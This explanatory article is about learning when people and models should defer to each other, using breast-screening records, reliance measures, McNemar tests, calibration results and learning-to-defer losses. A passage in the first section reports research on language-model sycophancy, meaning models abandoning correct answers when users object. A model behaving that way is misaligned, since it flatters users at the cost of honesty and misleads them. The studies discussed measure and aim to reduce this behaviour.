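# Learning when to defer from records of past human and model disagreements

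## What is a disagreement record, and what does deferring in both directions mean?

A disagreement record is a log of cases in which a person and a model gave different answers to the same question. A model here is anything that computes an answer from data, from a short formula for parole decisions to a large language model. The record includes both answers and the correct one, if it later became known. Hospitals, courts and forecasting tournaments all produce such cases. When the correct answer is known, a case shows which party should have deferred to the other, and enough of these cases might teach people and models when to defer to each other.

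Breast screening gives a clear example. In May 2023 Yvonne Cook, a woman in her sixties from Aberdeen, had a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two human readers look at every mammogram there, and the routine reading ended with no recall. Mia, a commercial AI system running in the background, flagged the image. Senior readers then looked again, with the regions Mia had marked as suspicious outlined on the screen, and called Cook back. A scan showed a small tumour, and she had surgery that December. Her story comes from the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. They counted a cancer only when examination of tissue from surgery or a biopsy had confirmed it.

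Cook's entry in a disagreement record would list the readers' answer (no recall), the model's answer (recall), and the tissue result (cancer). The tissue result is the *ground truth*, the fact used to score both answers.

An *override* is a person's decision against the model's recommendation. The readers who cleared Cook's mammogram disagreed with Mia but did not override it, because the study did not show them Mia's opinion. The senior panel did see the opinion and could either override it or defer to it, as the panel did in Cook's case. Anyone who reads such a log has to know whether each answer was given with or without sight of the model's advice. Independent answers let one compare the person with the model, while those given after the advice show how the person treats it.

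A *deferral rule* determines, for each case, whether to use the model's answer or the person's. Two examples are "always follow the readers" and "follow Mia when its malignancy score (from 0 to 1) is above 0.9, and the readers otherwise". A better rule might account for what information each has. Mia scores only the current mammogram, while the senior readers can compare it with earlier ones and notice that a suspicious spot has not changed in years. Those earlier images are the readers' *private information*, meaning information about the case that the model doesn't have.

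Ground truth depends on how a study defines it. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) counted a woman as positive if pathology showed cancer within 39 months of her mammogram. A negative case generally needed a normal result and then a normal follow-up mammogram at least 24 months later. Suppose a reader clears an image, a model flags it, and a tumour is found 30 months later. The model was right by this definition, but the reader would have been right if follow-up had ended at the screening visit. The model might also have marked the wrong part of the breast, so Warren and colleagues had experts draw a box around nearly every cancer and compared the boxes with the regions the model had marked.

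Cook's disagreement was *resolved* quickly because the panel recalled her. Had the panel dismissed the flag, she would not have had a biopsy, and the disagreement would have stayed open until a later screening or a symptom. A large log can therefore contain few resolved disagreements.

Disagreement records existed before AI screening. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* uses data from 46 English centres between 2012 and 2014, where two expert readers judged each mammogram and a third reader or a group settled any disagreement. A national database stored the readers' decisions with each woman's clinical information. If a model took the second reader's place, the same database would record disagreements between people and a model.

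### The four ways deference can go

When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has cancer, exactly one of them is right. With more than two possible answers, both can be wrong. A person who receives the model's answer can defer to it or keep their own, and the model's answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The same four apply when a model receives a correction from a person.

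| The advice is | The receiver | Person receiving a model's answer | Model receiving a person's correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | defers | Follows a right model | Accepts a right correction; its wrong answer becomes right |
| Right | holds | Rejects a right model (under-reliance) | Rejects a right correction; its wrong answer stays |
| Wrong | defers | Follows a wrong model (over-reliance) | Accepts a wrong correction; its right answer becomes wrong |
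| Wrong | holds | Rejects a wrong model (a sound override) | Rejects a wrong correction; its right answer stays |

Psychologists use "automation bias" for people's tendency to follow wrong advice from an automated aid, and "algorithm aversion" for their tendency to reject an algorithm when it is the better guide.

A person can score well without judging when to defer. In the experiment of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials, so a participant could have scored 75% by following it every time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

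To measure that, one needs the person's own first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that where person and AI agree from the start, nobody can infer reliance. Its two measures use only the disagreements:

- *Relative AI-reliance*: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI right, the share in which the person switched.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held.

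Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 60 cases. The model is right in 40 of them, and the doctor switches to its answer in 30 of those, which gives a relative AI-reliance of 0.75. The doctor is right in the other 20 and keeps their own answer in 8, which gives a relative self-reliance of 0.4. The doctor therefore switched 75% of the time when the model was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, so they distinguished good advice from bad only a little. Someone who always follows the model has an AI-reliance of 1 and a self-reliance of 0, and these scores are reversed for someone who never follows it.

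Work on the model's side grew largely out of concern about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, and much of it counts only one of the four outcomes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists all four patterns of answers before and after a challenge but measures only the change from right to wrong, on 1,000 questions that every model had first answered correctly. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on this test. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) argues that a model has to accept right answers from others as well as resist wrong ones, and that too much stress on resistance could make it impossible to persuade.

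Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, puts the two halves into one formula. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly at first. Let *k*, the cave rate, be the share of those right answers that it abandons when a user objects, and let *c*, the correction rate, be the share of its wrong answers that it repairs. The objection then changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Take a model that repairs 40% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones. The break-even point is 80%. If the model starts at 90%, objections cost it 5 points, even though it is four times as ready to drop a wrong answer as a right one, because it has so many more right answers to lose.

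Lee objected only by asking the model "Are you sure?", whether its answer was right or wrong. A correction in a disagreement record comes from someone who reached a different answer, perhaps for a good reason, so the relevant *a* is the model's accuracy on the disputed cases alone, which is probably lower than its overall accuracy.

Even the full table of answers and outcomes does not show whether the receiver had grounds for switching. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier test, SycEval, for treating every change in correctness as sycophancy, "progressive" if the answer improved and "regressive" if it got worse. A model that yields to a valid argument can then get the same label as one that yields to pressure alone. Similarly, a tired radiologist who accepts every flag will sometimes follow the model when it is right, and the log will show a success.

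### Whose answer is right, and who decides

So far, deference has concerned whose answer is more likely to be right. It can also concern who is entitled to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgments (such as a doctor's diagnosis) are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to do something. Most theorists of political authority hold that a legitimate directive binds because of who issued it, whatever its content. The philosopher Joseph Raz adds that it displaces some competing reasons instead of outweighing them. For example, a manager's instruction can displace an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous.

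Deferring to others about what is true doesn't require letting them decide what to do. Suppose the panel diagnoses a woman with cancer, the model's output agrees, and she thinks both are wrong. She would do well to defer to them about whether she has cancer, but whether to have the biopsy is still her decision, and their better judgment gives them no right to go ahead without her consent.

A model can also defer in what it does without changing what it believes. In its January 2026 constitution for the language model Claude, the AI company Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". The request applies only to Claude's conduct, so Claude can still believe that an overseer is wrong, and may be correct.

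Resolved disagreements are evidence about who is likely to be right. If a model was right in 90 of 100 disputes of some kind, that is a good reason to believe it in the next one, but it doesn't by itself mean the model should make the final decision. A hospital could cite the 90 cases when it chooses how much decision-making to hand over to the model, but it would be using authority it already had.

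In practice the two questions are hard to separate, because many logs record actions rather than beliefs. De Vries and colleagues' panel was instructed to recall women with visibly suspicious findings and women with subtle changes that might indicate cancer. The threshold for a subtle change depends on how many healthy women one is willing to recall for each cancer found. Two readers who both put the chance of cancer at 3% can disagree about recall because they weigh unnecessary recalls against missed cancers differently, and a biopsy can't show which weighting is right.

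### Two older questions

One of the two main sources of learning when to defer is rejection learning, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) traces this work to C. K. Chow, who examined the trade-off between a classifier's error rate and the share of cases it rejects. Usually the designer sets a fixed penalty for each case the model passes on, so the model passes when its expected error exceeds that penalty. *Predict Responsibly* replaces the fixed penalty with the error of whoever receives the case. It gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is highly uncertain about the non-pigmented kind. A model that considers only its own uncertainty will pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer anyway. Where the doctor knows an illness well, the model should pass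 more readily than its own uncertainty suggests. If the receiver were equally good on every case, the two methods would coincide, so rejection learning is a special case of what the paper calls *learning to defer*.

A classifier that abstains can learn from its own answers and the correct ones, but a model that defers also needs the person's answers. Madras and colleagues found real decision data hard to obtain and evaluate, and ran their experiments with partly simulated decision-makers. They modelled deference only from the model to the person, who decides the cases the model passes on. A person choosing whether to follow the model faces the reverse problem, and can use the same records of the model's answers, the person's answers and the correct answers.

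The other source is a dispute in psychology over clinical and statistical prediction. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of the psychologist Paul Meehl's work, credits him with bringing the dispute to the centre of applied psychology. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with parole in Pennsylvania, where a recommendation goes from prison staff to a case analyst and then to an interviewer. A prediction is clinical if an official reads the file and forms a judgment, and statistical if a formula weighs the items in the file. The distinction depends only on how the information is combined, so a prediction can be statistical even if the formula includes an interviewer's impression, entered as a number.

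Meehl also described a case that defences of human override still rely on. A formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, which has no term for this decisive fact because broken legs are so rare. The example is persuasive because anyone can check the leg and nobody doubts what it implies. A hunch that the professor seemed out of sorts would also be information the formula lacks, but its value would be much less certain, even though it may seem just as decisive to the person who has it. A log that stored the reason for each override along with the outcome could help to distinguish decisive facts from hunches. If one kind of reason kept proving sound, the model's designers could add it to the formula, and it would no longer be information that only the human had.

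### Three measures

Two standard measures for comparing people and models are *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that a reader or model catches, and *specificity*, the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and a model flags 8 of them along with 50 of the 990 women without cancer. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is about 95%, but only 8 of its 58 flags are correct, roughly one in seven, because so few of the women have cancer. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so two equally skilled parties can disagree often because they use different thresholds.

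*Calibration* applies to answers given as probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance come true, and likewise for every other probability. This is different from being able to tell cases apart. Someone who gave each of those 1,000 women a 1% chance of cancer would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which women had it. A model could also rank the women perfectly by risk while stating every probability ten times too low. Deciding when to defer calls for both abilities. A doctor who puts the chance of cancer at 40% and sees 70% from the model can weigh the two figures against each other only if both are calibrated.

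## How much can past disagreements tell us about whom to follow?

Suppose a hospital has a doctor's answers, a model's answers and the truth for *N* yes-or-no cases, and wants to know which of the two is more accurate. Let *b* be the number of cases in which only the model is right, and *c* the number in which only the doctor is right. The model's accuracy is the share of cases that both get right plus *b*/*N*, and the doctor's is the same share plus *c*/*N*. Subtracting removes the shared part:

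model's accuracy − doctor's accuracy = (*b* − *c*)/*N*.

On a yes-or-no question, the human and the model disagree in exactly the *b* and *c* cases, where one is right and the other is wrong, so the cases where they agree don't help us choose between them. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of AI methods for answering questions about videos, concludes that a comparison on *N* shared cases has an effective sample of only *b* + *c*.

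If the model is fixed, the answers are yes-or-no and all errors are equally serious, past disagreements are enough to choose between the model and the doctor. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and the model is right in 650 of those and the doctor in 350. The model is then 3 percentage points more accurate overall, whatever happened in the other 9,000 cases. If both were right in 8,600 of those, the model's accuracy is 92.5% and the doctor's 89.5%. If both were right in only 6,000, the figures are 66.5% and 63.5%. The agreements still help show whether either is good enough to use at all, and they also matter if engineers retrain the model, because some old agreements will turn into disagreements.

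### Being right, given that the other party disagrees

In this example, the doctor is right 89.5% of the time overall and the model 92.5%. When they disagree, the doctor is right only 35% of the time and the model 65%, so the doctor's high overall accuracy is not a good reason to hold out against the model.

The philosopher Adam Elga based his account of disagreement on this conditional probability. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that people whose adviser disagrees with them should ask how likely they would have thought they were to be right if the two disagreed, judging before they worked through the question. He calls two people "peers" if they are equally likely to be mistaken when they disagree, whatever their intelligence or training.

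The circumstances of the disagreement also matter. If someone thinks a friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of their hot-weather disagreements, they should be 80% confident that the friend is wrong when they disagree on a hot day. Similarly, if two people who are equally good at arithmetic calculate each person's share of a modest restaurant bill and get $28 and $280, the one who got $28 can favour that answer, because they would have expected beforehand to be right in most cases where the other's answer seemed absurd to them.

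In his main argument, Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed. After many races, that friend would be almost certain of having the better record, and so of being the better judge, without seeing any results. Elga finds this absurd. If he is right, a log of unresolved disagreements, however long, gives neither side any evidence that it is the better judge.

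Elga attributes to Thomas Kelly the rival view that whoever has read the evidence correctly may stand firm. Elga replies that even the better judge gets no evidence of being better just by comparing verdicts. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, objects that the outcome can depend on whether a person applies Elga's rule before or after taking in other evidence. Bogardus (2009), in *A vindication of the equal-weight view*, agrees that peers deserve equal weight but rejects Elga's explanation of the apparent exceptions. A record of resolved disagreements avoids part of this dispute, since one can count how often each party was right instead of starting from an opinion about it.

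### When the better party changes

The log can have columns for the circumstances of each disagreement. Suppose the 10,000 cases are mammograms, and 300 of the disagreements concern women with earlier images on file, which only the doctor can see. These women are group B, and the rest are group A.

| Group | Disagreements | Model right | Doctor right | Better to follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
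| A: no earlier images | 700 | 595 | 105 | Model |
| B: earlier images | 300 | 55 | 245 | Doctor |
| All | 1,000 | 650 | 350 | Model |

Following the model in group A and the doctor in group B gives the right answer in 595 + 245 = 840 of the 1,000 disagreements. That is 190 more than following the model every time, and it raises accuracy over all 10,000 cases by 1.9 percentage points.

Using the record improves on the rule "follow whoever is better overall" only if the better party changes with some feature of the case, as it does between these two groups. Suppose instead that the model had been right in 490 of the 700 disagreements in group A and 160 of the 300 in group B. Its success rates would differ (70% and 53%), but it would be the better guide in both groups, so the best rule would be to follow it everywhere.

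That feature also has to be visible before anyone knows the correct answer. It can be as simple as the model's own confidence score, as in CoDoC, a deferral system for medical images. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that a deferral rule must be calibrated finely enough to identify where each party is better, and that this is unattainable when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. Group B is an intermediate case. The system cannot see the earlier images, but it can see that they exist, which is enough to find most of the doctor's advantage but not to pick out the 55 cases in which the doctor had earlier images and was still wrong.

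### More than two answers, and unequal costs

With more than two possible answers, the formula (*b* − *c*)/*N* still holds, but *b* and *c* no longer cover every disagreement, because both parties can give different wrong answers. Suppose a doctor and a model choose among five diagnoses and disagree 1,000 times. The model is right in 400 of these cases, the doctor in 250 and neither in 350. The model is wrong in 600 of the disagreements but is still the better one to follow, because the doctor is wrong in 750. A log that stored only "model wrong" wouldn't show this, because the doctor may have been wrong too. No rule for choosing between the two can get more than 650 of these cases right.

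Unequal costs change the weights. Let *M* be the harm of missing a cancer, *U* the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, and *p* the probability of cancer. A biopsy has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*U*, and going without one has an expected harm of *pM*. The biopsy is therefore the better choice when *p* is above

*U*/(*U* + *M*).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general formula and notes that it can be best to act as if something is true when it is probably false. For example, a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer how someone weighs the two kinds of error from their threshold for acting. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His threshold implies that he considers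 a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

Now suppose that in all 300 group B disagreements the model flagged the image and the doctor cleared it. The model was right in 55 of them, or 18.3%. If a missed cancer is four times as bad as a false alarm, following the doctor causes 55 × 4 = 220 units of harm and following the model causes 245, so the doctor is still a slightly better guide. If a missed cancer is five times as bad, the threshold for following the model falls to one in six, and following the doctor causes 275 units of harm. The hospital should then follow the model, even though it is wrong in more than four-fifths of these disagreements.

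The thresholds reverse when the doctor wants a biopsy and the model would clear the image. If a missed cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy, the hospital should follow the model in these cases only if it is right more than 80% of the time. A log therefore needs separate counts for the two directions of disagreement. Cases where the doctor and model agree still don't affect the comparison, because the same action on the same patient does the same harm whoever recommended it.

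Like the threshold for recalling a woman after screening, the ratio is a value judgment, and it belongs to whoever is entitled to decide.

### How many disagreements are enough

Suppose the log for group B contained only 20 disagreements, and the doctor was right in 12 of them. That is 60%, but a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the doctor's success rate runs from roughly 36% to 81%, so the model could easily be right more often than the doctor. With the doctor right in 245 of 300 disagreements, the interval is roughly 77% to 86%.

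McNemar's test turns this comparison into a formula. If the two parties are equally accurate, each case that only one of them gets right is like a coin toss. The count *b* should then be close to half of *b* + *c*, with a standard deviation of half the square root of *b* + *c*. The test measures how many standard deviations *b* lies from that midpoint:

*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*).

Values beyond about 2 in either direction occur by chance about 5% of the time. A 12–8 split gives 0.9 and a 245–55 split gives 11, ignoring the sign, which only shows who is ahead.

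The choice of McNemar test matters when records are small. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions and found the usual "exact" one too cautious. In one of their examples, doctors checked 161 myeloma patients before and after a further round of therapy. Sixteen patients gained a complete response and six lost one. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.053, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, gives 0.035. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios that Fagerland and colleagues tried, and they recommend it for general use.

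A hospital needs more disagreements to tell whom to follow when the two parties are right almost equally often. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, calculates that detecting a 75–25 split with 80% probability takes about 30 disagreements. By the standard approximation, a 65–35 split takes about 85 and a 55–45 split about 780. If the parties disagree in one case in ten, collecting 780 disagreements takes about 7,800 cases, and the hospital also needs to know the correct answer for every disagreement.

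The size of the overall gap in accuracy between two parties is a poor guide to how many cases are needed to detect it, because the power of McNemar's test depends on how their disagreements split (*Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, 2026). If the parties disagree in 10% of cases, a 3-point gap means the disagreements split 65–35, which takes about 850 cases to detect. If they disagree in 40% of cases, the same gap means a split of about 54–46, which takes around 3,500.

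These figures assume that the cases are independent. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten language models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. The number rose to six once Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject. Disagreements that share a doctor or a scanner are also similar, so 300 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones.

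### False reversals

A hospital looking for groups like A and B will usually try many features, and some will show a reversal by luck. If the model is right in 65% of disagreements of every kind, and an analyst divides the 1,000 disagreements into 50 groups of 20, the doctor will be right more often than the model in about three of the groups by chance. Following the doctor in those groups would make future decisions worse.

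Medicine has a well-known example of this. In a trial of more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, 804 of those given aspirin died of vascular causes within a month, compared with 1,016 of those not given it. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes how the investigators then divided the patients by astrological sign and picked out the least promising results. Among patients born under Libra or Gemini, there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without, so the drug appeared not to help them.

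Other false reversals have been harder to recognise. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a 1978 trial with only 179 women suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women whose blood flow to the brain had been briefly interrupted. US regulators approved it for men only and did not include women until 1998.

The risk of a false finding grows quickly with the number of features tested. In the simulations of *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine*, testing three irrelevant features gave about a 14% chance of at least one false finding. With 20 independent features, the chance would be 64%.

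*An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* lists some safeguards: choosing a few groups before looking at the data, stating which way the difference should go, and testing whether the groups differ from each other instead of testing each one alone. The earlier-images rule would do well on all of these if someone had proposed it in advance, because there is a reason to expect the difference and the gap between 85% and 18% is very large.

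Peto also suggests relying on the overall result and giving little weight to any one subgroup's result. For the group with 12 doctor successes in 20, one could add 40 cases at the doctor's overall success rate of 35%. The estimate becomes (12 + 14)/60, or 43%, which favours the model. With 245 successes in 300, the same adjustment gives 76%, which still favours the doctor. The choice of 40 is a judgment. A larger number would hide some real reversals, and the record is more useful than a simple ranking only because it can reveal them.

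### Why separate calibration is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that two calibrated parties cannot safely replace a joint record with a shortcut such as following whoever states the more confident probability.

The theorem covers any fixed rule that takes the parties' calibrated probabilities and returns yes or no. A rule is "reliable" if, in every possible population of cases, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party. This is a low bar, yet the theorem shows that only rules that essentially always follow the same party meet it. Averaging the probabilities and taking a majority vote are both unreliable.

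An invented population of 130 cases shows how this can happen. Half of each row's cases have the answer yes and half no.

| Cases | Model's confidence in its answer | Doctor's confidence in their answer | Answers | Who is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 90% | 90% | Same | Both |
| 20 | 60% | 60% | Same | Both in 8 cases, neither in 12 |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | Opposite | Doctor |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | Opposite | Model |

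Suppose both parties are calibrated. Each is 90% confident in 100 cases and right in 90 of them, and 60% confident in 30 cases and right in 18. Each alone gets 108 of the 130 right. Following the more confident party gets only 98 right, because that party is wrong in every disagreement, and averaging the probabilities does no better. Someone with the joint record would notice this pattern, which neither party's own calibration record shows, and get 118 right by following the less confident party.

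The general proof is similar. If a rule does not always follow the same party, then for each party there are some stated probabilities at which the rule goes against it. Peng and colleagues construct a population for each party in which the rule is wrong at exactly those probabilities. There the rule does worse than that party and no better than any other, although every party remains calibrated. They then mix these populations in equal parts, and in the mixture the rule does worse than every party.

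The one exception is that deferring to a calibrated party is safe when it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because it is then always right. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest having one party decide and the other override only obvious errors, as automated line calls do in tennis. A stated probability of 95% is not enough, because it may be far from calibrated among the cases where the other party disagrees.

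The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't establish how often averaging fails in practice. It also applies only when answers are scored as right or wrong. If the parties are scored by the squared error of their probabilities, averaging is never worse than the worse party. Other methods of combining judgments do have guarantees, but they require either independent errors, which we can't assume when a doctor and a model look at the same image, or learning the joint distribution of the parties' answers and the truth. A record of resolved disagreements provides part of the information needed to estimate that distribution.

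### Does the person add anything the model lacks?

A person who is less accurate than the model may still have useful information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. Their null hypothesis is that the person's answer gives no information about the outcome beyond what is already in the model's inputs.

The test pairs cases with identical inputs, randomly swaps the two human answers within each pair, and counts the errors again. If the person has no information beyond those inputs, the swaps should remove errors as often as they add them. If the swaps nearly always add errors, the person must have been telling apart cases that the model cannot distinguish.

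Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard formula, rates these patients' risk from nine characteristics. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

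| Rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The formula is much more accurate than the doctors, but its most accurate version misses more than a quarter of the patients who needed care. When it is set to match the doctors' sensitivity of 99%, it does slightly worse than they do. Much of the formula's apparent advantage therefore reflects how strongly the doctors wanted to avoid sending a sick patient home.

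The swaps gave a clearer result. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, exchanging the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. The other pairs made no difference, much as agreements don't count in McNemar's test. A result this one-sided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. No model limited to those nine inputs could fully reproduce what the doctors were using. They may have considered whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

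A model with more inputs might still capture it. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, but admission to hospital may well affect it. Hospitals often never learn what would have happened under the other decision. That problem is smaller here because separate specialists chose the urgent treatments and the data included readmissions. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are meant to change what happens to students, so a link between action and outcome could mean that the help worked.

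A positive result shows that the doctors know something the score does not contain, but not for which patients their judgment should override the score. With 44 informative pairs in 1,000, even a large hospital system would have few cases from which to learn when to do so.

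## How do algorithms turn the record into a deferral rule?

In the mammogram example, someone had to think that earlier images might matter and divide the disagreements by hand. A learning-to-defer algorithm automates that search. It receives past cases, each with features (such as the image or the patient's age), the person's answer and the correct answer. From these it learns a deferral rule and, in many versions, the model itself.

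### The loss and its best rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a formulation that much later work uses. Let *x* be the features of a case, *y* the truth and *m* the person's answer. The algorithm learns two functions. The classifier *h* gives an answer, *h*(*x*), and the rejector *r* equals 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the classifier's answer stands. The loss is the error rate of the two together:

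*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[(1 − *r*(*x*)) · 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) · 1{*m* ≠ *y*}].

E is the average over all cases, and each 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The loss increases when the classifier gets a kept case wrong or the person gets a deferred case wrong. If the classifier is fixed, the best rejector depends only on the cases that exactly one of them gets right. McNemar's test also depends only on these cases.

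Mozannar and Sontag prove which rule makes this loss as small as possible. The classifier should give the most probable answer, and the case should go to the person when

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* = *k* | *x*),

where the maximum is over the possible answers *k*. The left side is the person's chance of being right on cases with these features, and the right side is the classifier's. The rule cannot use the person's private information directly, but that information raises the person's success rate and so the left side. If the person's time is expensive, the designer can require the left side to exceed the right by some margin.

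### A loss that training can reduce

An algorithm has to estimate these probabilities from past cases, but the error rate is hard to minimise directly. Neural networks learn by repeatedly moving their parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. A small change to the parameters usually changes none of a classifier's answers, so the error rate stays the same and gives no direction to move in. Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smoother function chosen to lead to the same decisions. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, gives the best rule for the original loss.

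Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network produces a score for each answer and one for deferring, and a standard function called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss on a single case is

−log *p*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *p*(defer),

where *p*(*y*) is the share of the true answer. The first term falls as the true answer's share rises. The second falls as the share for deferring rises, but it applies only when the person was right.

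To see why this works, take all cases with the same features, and let *q* be the person's chance of being right on them. The average loss is then a sum of −log terms, with weight P(*k*) on each answer and weight *q* on deferring. Such a sum is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights, which add up to 1 + *q*:

*p*(*k*) = P(*k*)/(1 + *q*) and *p*(defer) = *q*/(1 + *q*).

Dividing everything by 1 + *q* doesn't change the order, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the classifier. Suppose the classifier gives two diagnoses probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the doctor is right 80% of the time. The shares are 0.39 and 0.17 for the diagnoses and 0.44 for deferring, so the case goes to the doctor.

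### Probabilities above 100%

The doctor's estimated chance of being right is *p*(defer)/(1 − *p*(defer)), where *p*(defer) is the share for deferring. In the example, this is 0.44/0.56, or about 80%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that this estimate can exceed 100%. A doctor who is always right should produce a share of 0.5, but softmax allows any share up to 1, and a share of 0.6 gives an estimate of 150%.

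They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The estimate of the expert's success rate was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped those estimates at 100%, the estimated and actual success rates still differed by an average of 7.58 percentage points.

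The case may still go to the right party, since any share above one half means "defer". But a clinic that sends cases to a doctor only if the doctor's advantage is at least 10 points needs an accurate estimate of that advantage. Capping an estimate at 100% would also lead the clinic to see no risk of error in cases where the doctor was often wrong.

Verma and Nalisnick propose replacing the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no questions, one for each possible answer ("is it this one?") and one for the expert ("will the expert be right?"). Each score goes through its own function, which gives a value between 0 and 1, so the result for the expert is a direct estimate of the chance that the expert is right. They prove that this *one-vs-all* loss is also consistent. In the same test, it reduced the calibration gap to 3.01 points, and its accuracy across their experiments was similar to or better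 than the softmax method's. But the probabilities for the different answers no longer have to add up to 1, and the method might do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare, both of which are common in medical records.

### Fitting the model to the person

A simpler approach is to train the most accurate classifier possible, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and defer when the person is more likely to be right than the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case where this fails. There are two groups of patients, the classifier can only separate diagnoses with a straight line, and the doctor makes no mistakes on the larger group. A classifier trained alone fits one line to both groups and fits neither well. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can fit just the smaller group, because the larger group goes to the doctor.

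Consistency doesn't guarantee that training will find this solution, because it assumes a model of unrestricted form. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) prove that finding it can be intractable. Even when some linear classifier and linear rejector together make no errors, no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless NP = RP. Most experts doubt that NP = RP, since it would mean that a large family of apparently hard problems has fast randomised solutions.

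In the proof, the person always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only where the rejector keeps the case and the classifier outputs "yes", which is the overlap of two regions with straight boundaries. Computer scientists already knew that learning such an overlap is hard. Without deferral, a standard method quickly finds a straight line that separates the cases perfectly, if one exists.

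The problem is hard in general, but instances of moderate size may still be solvable. Mozannar and colleagues' exact method gives every past case two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the classifier is wrong (error) and one for whether the case is deferred (*r*). Multiplying these variables would make the problem much harder for standard software, so the method replaces the product (1 − *r*) × error with the equivalent max(0, error − *r*). The software can then find the pair of lines with the fewest errors on the past cases.

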